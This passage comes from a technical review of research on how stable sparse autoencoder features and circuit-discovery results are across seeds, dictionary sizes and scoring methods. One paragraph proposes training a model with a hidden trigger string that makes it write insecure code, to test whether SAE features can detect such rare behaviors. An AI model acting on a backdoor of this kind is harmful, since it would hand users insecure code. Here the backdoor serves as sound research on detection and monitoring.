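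But a plausible description doesn't show that a feature is stable. The team also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but few recurred across seeds. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a failure that automatic descriptions don't reveal.

Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

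### Basis ambiguity in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They call this *basis ambiguity*. For example, suppose part of a model's activity varies within a plane, and three runs each use three directions, 120 degrees apart, to describe it:

| Run | Angles of the three directions | Cosine of each feature with its best match in run A | Features that count as shared with run A |
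|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, 120°, 240° | 1 | All |
| B | 45°, 165°, 285° | 0.71 | All |
| C | 60°, 180°, 300° | 0.50 | None |

Every point in the plane lies on or between two neighboring directions, so each run can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active features. The runs are equally accurate, but under the matching rule all of run B's features match run A's and none of run C's do, so a difference of 15 degrees changes the measured stability from 100% to zero.

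The training method can favor one of these runs. Run A represents the point (1, 0) with one feature at an activation of 1, while run C needs two features, each with an activation of 1. A TopK SAE that allows two or more active features doesn't favor either run. An L1 penalty would be twice as large for run C, so if most activations lie along run A's directions, a ReLU SAE trained with this penalty should tend to find those directions. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, the penalty doesn't favor any one set of directions.

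Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while the features the SAEs learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. However, the features learned for the plane occupied much the same subspace in different runs.

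They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The subspace that best fitted one run's unstable features fitted other runs' unstable features almost as well. This suggests using the subspace as a coarser unit that stays the same when the seed changes.

Using the plane instead of the individual directions loses their names. If run A's directions stand for French, dogs and digits, the plane shows only that the activations carry some mixture of the three. A point's position in the plane may still distinguish them, but someone would need labeled examples to learn which positions correspond to dogs. Deleting the whole plane to remove the model's information about dogs would also remove its information about French and digits.

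The loss is much greater in GPT-2, because the subspace is far larger than a plane. Its effective rank, which the team used to measure its size, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. For stable features, the effective rank was about 80%. Knowing that a feature lies somewhere in 450 dimensions tells us much less than knowing its direction. The team says its results don't prove that every unstable feature comes from basis ambiguity.

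### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to identify them from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. With 64 active features per token, about 64% were stable. The share fell to 56% with 128 active features and to 3.4% with 256.

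Dead features, which never activate, made up 69% of the total and explain part of the collapse at 256. They don't explain all of it, because only about 16% of the live features were stable. Basis ambiguity may also contribute, because an SAE that can use more features at once has more ways to build the same vector. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a milder decline in GPT-2, from 62% of features stable with 32 active to 50% with 80 active.

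Lim and colleagues then predicted a feature's stability from six statistics, such as how often the feature is active and how much the reconstruction error grows without it. With 64 active features, the prediction ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Using frequency alone lowered this to 61%. The best single statistic was *neighbor crowding*, which gave 82%. It is a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE.

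Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, which surprised the team. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate the directions, as in the plane.

One possible reason is that a crowded region offers many chances for a false match. To check this, the team compared the activations of matched features on the same text. A stable feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so most of the matches seem genuine. This is evidence against the idea that crowding alone makes features interchangeable, but the check covered only stable features, so the unstable ones could still result from basis ambiguity.

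A prediction rule fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-160m as one fitted on that model's own features. On GPT-2 small it did worse than chance until the team rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised its score to 77%. Someone with only one SAE can therefore get a useful estimate of which features to trust, but fitting the rule still requires SAEs trained from several seeds on at least one model.

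### When direction and activity disagree

The cosine rule compares only directions, but an SAE feature also has an activation. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the similarity of two features' activations, z_j and z_k, as

ρ = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] · E[z_k²])

where E is the average over the text. The result is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their activations always rise and fall in proportion.

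They prove that two features can be identical by one measure of similarity and completely dissimilar by the other. Suppose a single direction records how formal a text is. One feature could be active for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2. They would have the same direction, with a cosine of 1, but would never be active together, so ρ would be 0. The opposite happens when two concepts always occur together at the same strength. Their features can be at right angles, with a cosine of 0, and still have identical activations.

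To compare whole SAEs by activity, the team uses *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. It works as follows:

1. Give each feature a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation, which the team calls its energy.
2. Set the cost of moving a unit of weight from feature j in one run to feature k in the other at 2(1 − ρ), so that moving weight between features with the same activity is free.
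3. Find the cheapest plan in which every feature in the first run sends out all its weight and every feature in the second receives exactly its own. An extra term spreads the weight slightly, which makes the plan unique.

The plan's total cost measures how much the runs differ. Unlike one-to-one matching, the plan can divide a feature among several counterparts. In SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories, one run had a feature for *mom*, *dad* and *my*. The plan assigned nearly 99% of that feature's weight to a feature with the same top words in another run, but this weight made up only 55% of the second feature's total. The first feature therefore has a clear counterpart, but the second also covers activity that the first does not, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

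Neither kind of similarity guarantees that two features affect the model in the same way. If later layers respond only to the small difference between two nearly parallel directions, the features can push the output in opposite directions.

### When the most important features are unstable

The features that matter most to a model's predictions can be unstable, even though the masking test suggests that unstable features matter little. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

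The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which make the activations vary mostly along one direction. In the affected models, this direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance. A TopK SAE can represent it with a single feature, or with several features that each point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Each seed tends to produce a different set of features. Removing one feature from a set breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes that feature look important.

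These features make up only about 1% of the total. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, which fits the masking result. But the exception matters most among the features ranked highest in importance, which researchers often study.

One of two changes that largely fixed the problem was adding a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This is direct evidence that an L1 penalty can resolve an ambiguity that TopK leaves open.

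The other change was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the SAEs reconstructed the rest of the activations more accurately. But the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the ordinary instability remained.

### Whether stability has a price

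Changing the training method can make all the features more stable, but often at the expense of reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several methods on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Training method | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (must work at several values of k) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
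| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

At these similar levels of sparsity, every gain in stability comes with lower explained variance. If this trade-off were unavoidable, researchers would have to choose between features that recur across seeds and features that describe the activations well.

*Pooling* seems to avoid the choice. The team collected the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable features. An SAE initialized with the least recurrent features did worse than one initialized with random weights and given the same brief training.

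The high stability is partly due to selection, since the team chose the features because they recurred. The more informative result is that the explained variance didn't fall. The pooled SAE did slightly better on two of four other tests and slightly worse on the other two. Its features became somewhat less stable during the extra training, which suggests that some less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling requires several training runs, so these results don't show that a single run could do as well.

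Weight regularization needs only one run. It adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested a weight penalty on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The penalty affected only the encoder because every decoder direction had a fixed length. Under a strict matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of live features that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

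But most of the features died. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. So the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. They suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary SAE of that size.

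The remaining features were more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but this counts only features with a valid description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it.

Overall, the evidence is against a fixed trade-off. Pooling made features more stable with almost no loss of explained variance, and correcting for the dominant direction made the top features more stable and improved reconstruction. This supports defenders of fine units, who blame much of the instability on the tools. It is still unclear whether one training run can make nearly all features stable without losing accuracy or discarding most of the dictionary.

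### Unstable features and rare behaviors

Explained variance and average prediction loss barely reflect rare behaviors. If removing a set of features raised the loss by 1 on one token in 100,000, the average would rise by only 0.00001. Pooling could therefore discard features that a rare behavior depends on with little change in either metric.

This could be a concern because unstable features are active less often than stable ones, and many respond to particular strings of letters, which could trigger a hidden behavior. Low-energy features also differ disproportionately between runs. In six comparisons across three models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the lowest-energy features, which held 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. Some rare concepts may not get a proper feature in any run. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs because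 ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly.

A direct test would need a model with a known rare behavior. For example, researchers could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain string appears in the prompt. They would then train many SAEs with different seeds on text in which the string is rare, and sort the features by how often they recur across seeds. They would remove groups of stable and unstable features that are active equally often, and measure the effect only on prompts that contain the string. Repeating the test with more common strings would show whether the result depends on the string's frequency.

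If removing the stable features stopped the behavior and removing the unstable ones did not, pooling would be safe in this case. If only the unstable features mattered, a pooled SAE would probably miss the behavior, and the explanation from a single SAE would change with the seed. The researchers could then remove the subspace that the unstable features share across runs. If that stopped the behavior every time without doing much other damage, the subspace would be a stable unit for monitoring the behavior, even though no single feature was. If none of these removals had any effect, the behavior would probably depend on the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

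## What a larger or smaller feature dictionary changes

Whoever trains an SAE chooses the size of its *dictionary*, the full list of features. Like the seed, this choice changes which features the SAE learns. A small dictionary has room only for broad features, while a large one can include many narrow ones, so the size controls granularity. If coarse units are more stable, features should be more consistent across seeds in small dictionaries than in large ones. But changing the size also changes what the broad features cover, so a feature labeled "punctuation" may respond to different tokens in dictionaries of different sizes.

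### What can happen to a punctuation feature

| Effect | Result | Condition | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Separate comma, period and question-mark features replace the punctuation feature | The dictionary has spare features, and training limits how many are active at once | Larger dictionaries |
| Absorption | The punctuation feature remains but is silent on commas, where a comma feature takes over | The specific concept occurs only together with the general one, and training rewards sparsity | Larger dictionaries |
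| Hedging | The punctuation feature's direction includes part of the comma direction | The dictionary has no room for a comma feature, and the two concepts are correlated | Smaller dictionaries |

Splitting does little harm if the new features are easy to find. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens with a lowercase *l* and another for tokens starting with a capital *L*, which an analyst can use together. But splitting doesn't show that the model makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on data drawn from two clusters. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two.

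Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model marks punctuation with a direction p and adds a direction c, at right angles to p, when the mark is a comma. Punctuation makes up 25% of tokens, and commas make up 5%. Two features can describe this in two ways:

| | Punctuation feature | Comma feature | Active on a comma | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | p | c | Both | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 |
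| With absorption | p | p + c | Comma feature only | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

Both versions reconstruct every token exactly, so their reconstruction errors are equal. Training with an L1 penalty encourages absorption because the activations then add up to less. The sum with absorption is still lower, at 0.27, if every direction must have length 1. Training a TopK SAE also encourages absorption, since it frees one of the k active features to represent something else. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one of them occurred only alongside another.

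*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes hedging to the reconstruction error instead. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one feature, whose activation is the token's component along its direction. If that direction is exactly p, the squared error is 1 on commas and 0 on other marks, or 0.050 per token on average. Tilting the direction toward c, until it contains about a quarter as much of c as of p, lowers the error on commas to 0.55 and raises the error on other marks to only 0.05. The average falls to 0.038, the lowest any single direction can achieve.

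In the team's simulation with the same frequencies, the SAE learned almost exactly this mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent the mixing, because every comma is a punctuation mark, so the mixed feature is active no more often than a pure one. When two concepts are only loosely correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent it.

To look for hedging in a real model, the team added 64 features to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, its direction should change along the new one. The old features changed far more in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but even with 65,536 features they changed more than expected by chance. When the team added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, it learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that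 lost the most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Hedging is an error only if the model represents the two concepts separately. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated concepts, in which case a merged feature describes the model correctly.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

To measure absorption in language models, the 2024 team used a concept with a clear right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they took these steps:

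1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the activations at a word whether it starts with that letter.
2. Find the SAE feature, or the few split features, that best detect the same letter.
3. Collect the words that the probe gets right but on which none of those features is active.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each other feature would lower the model's preference for the right letter.
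5. Count the word as absorbed if one feature has a much larger effect than the rest and points at least slightly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

In one dictionary, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on the word *short*, but a feature for *short* did. The *short* feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Removing the *short* feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S. Once the part of the feature along the probe's direction was deleted, removing the rest had no significant effect.

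Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in dictionaries with about 65,000 features than in those with about 16,000, and higher when fewer features were active per token. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35, but add that Chanin's team set its thresholds by hand and didn't estimate the test's false positive rate. The measured rate could also be too low, because the test misses words for which absorption is spread across several features. The test covers only spelling, so it doesn't show how often other features, such as one for deception, would have similar gaps.

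### New features and refinements

One dictionary size would be the natural choice if its features were unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such features *canonical* units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They looked for these units in SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small, and in two SAEs for larger models.

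*Stitching* tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by moving features into it from a larger one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represents largely the same information, which is now counted twice. There are too many combinations of features to test, so the method first sorts the larger dictionary's features by direction. In GPT-2, a feature counted as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and otherwise as a refinement. The method adds new features one at a time, but it adds refinements in groups and removes the old features they resemble. For example, three features for individual punctuation marks might replace one for punctuation in general.

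When a dictionary of 768 features was compared with one of 1,536, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 2.70 when this feature was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

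Some refinements resembled several old features at once, which suggests that larger dictionaries also combine concepts. A "blue square" feature, for example, lets the dictionary represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two. To take such combinations apart, the team trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

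Small dictionaries miss concepts, while many features in large ones combine simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a canonical list of features, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This supports the view that the unit of explanation should depend on the question being asked.

The evidence is stronger for missing concepts than for compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis covered only those directions, not activations or interventions. The model might still use "Einstein" as one unit, even if an SAE can decompose the "Einstein" direction into a sum.

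### Whether smaller dictionaries are more stable

Paulo and Belrose found that, for an MLP in Pythia-160M, the share of features common to dictionaries trained from two different random seeds fell as the dictionaries grew. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, but both changes increased the overlap between seeds.

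Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they varied dictionary size in three models. The table gives the share of stable features, those that recur in at least 95% of other runs:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
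| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |

The figure for GPT-2's layer 7 is lower than the 52% in the team's main experiment, so the trends are more informative than the exact values. The stable share fell from the smallest dictionary to the largest in seven of the nine cases, though sometimes only slightly. The share of features that almost never recur rose in five cases and fell in four. Smaller dictionaries are therefore often somewhat more stable, but not reliably.

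In all nine cases, the largest dictionary had at least 2.4 times as many stable features as the smallest, even where the share of stable features fell. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, where that share fell the most among the Gemma layers, the smallest dictionary had about 11,200 stable features and the largest about 33,400. Someone who can train several large dictionaries could therefore pool the features that recur across them instead of training a small one.

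Part of this increase may come from splitting. Suppose one run has a comma feature with direction p + 0.5c, and another has a period feature with direction p + 0.5d. Here d is a direction for periods, at right angles to both p and c. Their cosine similarity is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the comma feature would count as recurring even if the second run had no comma feature.

Very small dictionaries may be even more stable. In a control experiment by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the features in a 3,072-feature dictionary had a match in a second run. But Paulo and Belrose caution that earlier studies with such high agreement used ReLU SAEs, which are more stable, as well as smaller dictionaries.

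Any stability gained by using a small dictionary comes with less accurate reconstruction. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, which had between 35 and 44 features active on average, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.46 with 12,288 and 1.14 with 98,304. Small dictionaries also miss concepts such as "make sure", and their features are more likely to be hedged. A hedged feature can still be perfectly stable. In the one-feature example, the same tilted direction gives the lowest error for every seed, so every run should learn the same mixture of punctuation and comma. Agreement between runs would then not show whether the model represents the two separately.

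### Several sizes in one dictionary

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, holds several dictionary sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at all these sizes:

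L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. (The full loss also has a small term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.) Suppose the punctuation feature is among the first 2,048 and the comma feature comes later. If the punctuation feature stopped activating on commas, the error at the smallest size would increase. General features therefore tend to come early and keep activating on all the cases they cover, while later features add detail.

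With 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary SAE split the information across three. However, the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train.

The smallest levels are narrow dictionaries, however, so nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging makes the punctuation feature respond more strongly to commas, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues, in the hedging paper, therefore gave each level's error its own weight so that the two effects could partly cancel. In a simulation with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

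On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained a nested SAE in which each level had three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both an ordinary SAE and a nested one with equal weights on several measures, including how well single features detected known concepts. Putting more weight on the inner levels improved results on one test of how cleanly features separate concepts, but not on another that should measure the same thing. The researchers don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature, because the best balance depends on how often each concept occurs.

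The evidence on stability is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and others in which consistency between runs improved when successively longer prefixes of the dictionary were made to reconstruct the activations. HierarchicalTopK SAEs were relatively stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' own comparison, but they nest the number of active features, not the size of the dictionary.

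Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) are less optimistic in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They write that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same valuable features return in every run, so they try to carry those features over from one run to the next. After training a nested SAE, they estimated how much each feature in the smallest level affected the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect, froze those features' encoder directions, reinitialized everything else at random, and trained again.

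After seven such cycles, 197 features had been selected in both of the last two. SAEs trained around these features improved on several standard tests. But the features kept their encoder directions from one cycle to the next, so their repeated selection shows that they remained useful but doesn't show that independent runs would find them again.

### Whether one level is best

A nested SAE lets researchers compare levels within one dictionary, but the order of its levels may come from the training method. Shi and colleagues note that nesting imposes a hierarchy without showing that the model uses it. Training nested SAEs with several seeds and sets of level sizes could test this. If the "punctuation" feature moved to a later level whenever the sizes changed, the levels would reflect the settings more than the model.

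A second experiment could test which level is most useful for explaining behavior. For example, almost any punctuation mark makes a space or a line break likely to follow, while a comma also makes "but" more likely. Researchers could remove the same number of features from each level in turn and measure how much this changes both predictions and how much it harms unrelated ones. They would repeat this for many pairs of general and specific concepts, and check how often each level's features recur across seeds.

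If one level explained both kinds of behavior best and its features recurred at least as often as those at other levels, it would be a good default. If early levels worked best for general behaviors and later ones for specific behaviors, the choice would depend on which kind of behavior was being explained. If a level's features recurred most often but removing them affected neither prediction, the level would be stable but wouldn't explain either behavior.

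## How much circuits vary, and whether larger units vary less

SAE features change between runs partly because each run learns a new list of them. For circuits made of heads, neurons or edges, the model fixes the list of candidates in advance, so two runs can differ only in which ones they select. The selections still differ a great deal because of how the usual methods score the candidates and turn the scores into a circuit.

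### From edge scores to a circuit

The direct way to score an edge is to patch it and see how far the output moves. Méloux and colleagues put the cost at two passes through the model per edge and prompt, which is about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, and record what every component writes.
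2. Work backward from the clean prompt's output to get the gradient at every component's input, which is how much the output would change per unit of change there.
3. For each edge, multiply the difference in what the sending component writes by the gradient at the receiving component.
4. Repeat this for every pair of prompts and average each edge's scores.
5. Keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit.

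For an edge from component u to component v, step 3 gives

score(u → v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (gradient at the input of v)

EAP's weakness is that it measures the gradient at only one place. Suppose an edge carries a number that is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. The output rises one for one with this number until the number reaches 1, and then stays flat. Patching the edge would move the output by 1. But the gradient at the clean prompt is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

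The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and averages the results. If the number rises evenly from 0 to 2 across the blends, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

Wu and colleagues point out that the number may not rise evenly. If it reaches 1 only 80% of the way through, the average gradient is 0.8 and the score is 1.6. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the number actually moves at that stage, which again gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, while EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

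### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is present even when effects are measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on two tasks, naming who receives an object and completing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. An edge can matter more for some prompts than for others, so this variation isn't an error. With EAP, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise.

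Step 5 then turns small differences into all-or-nothing decisions. Suppose two edges with true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95 compete for the last place in a circuit, and their scores vary independently. If each edge's standard deviation is half its mean, a selection based on 100 prompts includes the wrong edge about 23% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this happens about 36% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, these error rates fall to about 1% and 13%, so noisier scores need many more prompts to reach the same accuracy.

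The average overlaps of 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts hide large differences between models and tasks:

| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Recipient | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Recipient | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
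| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Recipient | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Only one of the eight cases meets the team's tentative standard, an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under the bootstrap. That standard is hard to meet when circuits are tiny. If two circuits have seven edges each and differ in one, their Jaccard index is 6/8, or 0.75. In a comparison of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 33 edges.

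The bootstrap gives much less overlap than new data, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. But on the recipient task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, and those from new datasets on 15%. The two tests may not have compared equally good circuits, so the difference in overlap is weak evidence that resampling matters more than rewording.

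The analyst's settings can matter even more. The lowest overlap on the years task, 0.086, was between a circuit of 10 edges and a reference circuit of 28. Given those sizes, the overlap could have been at most 10/28, or 0.36. The two circuits shared three edges, far more than chance would give but far too few to call them the same circuit. Yet six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about the same share of prompts, 19% to 20%.

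Circuits also have a stable core. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can't distinguish a change in this core from a change among borderline edges.

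Switching to another algorithm is an even bigger change. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduce CircuitKIT, a library that runs many circuit-finding methods on the same model and data. They compared the top 15 components from each of six methods with 15 heads that earlier research had identified for the recipient task in GPT-2 small. EAP and EAP-IG each found nine of the heads. A method that splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts found none, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs. Its circuit still did well on both of the library's main faithfulness tests.

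### Noise in the method or variation in the model

Better scoring should reduce the noise in this variation. Wu and colleagues tested this by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and finding a circuit for each sample with both CEAP and EAP-IG. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, and kept different sentence templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Some of the instability under resampling therefore came from EAP-IG's scores.

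Changing the template, however, produced almost entirely different circuits. The team found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, and these circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits within the same group overlapped substantially.

This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues chose edges for each prompt. An average over several templates can be very stable even if it describes no single prompt well. For example, if half the prompts rely on one set of edges and half on another, every large sample will give roughly the same mixture.

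The mixture could mislead someone who wants to change the model's behavior. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that made the model favor plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, and the model then favored singular verbs.

They also asked whether models with mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, use one circuit for all templates. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. In one of the two tasks the increases were similar, so the higher overlap there is weak evidence that the templates had come to share a mechanism. Overlap between unrelated tasks is a stricter baseline than random selection, because it includes edges that the model uses for almost everything.

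*Certified Circuits* tries to make circuits more stable while keeping small units. Its units are neurons in image models (each one channel of a layer's output) and edges in GPT-2 small. The method runs the circuit search 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and includes a unit only if the search selects it nearly every time.

The result comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include or exclude a certified unit will stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

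r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. The default for images (p = 0.6, τ = 0.95) protects against one change. Protecting against five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in every run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges, depending on the task. So leaving out doubtful units can make a fine-grained explanation stable without merging fine-grained units into larger ones. But the guarantee covers only small edits to the dataset, not a new template or scoring method, and an edge that EAP-IG wrongly selects every time would still be certified.

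### Why larger units might vary less

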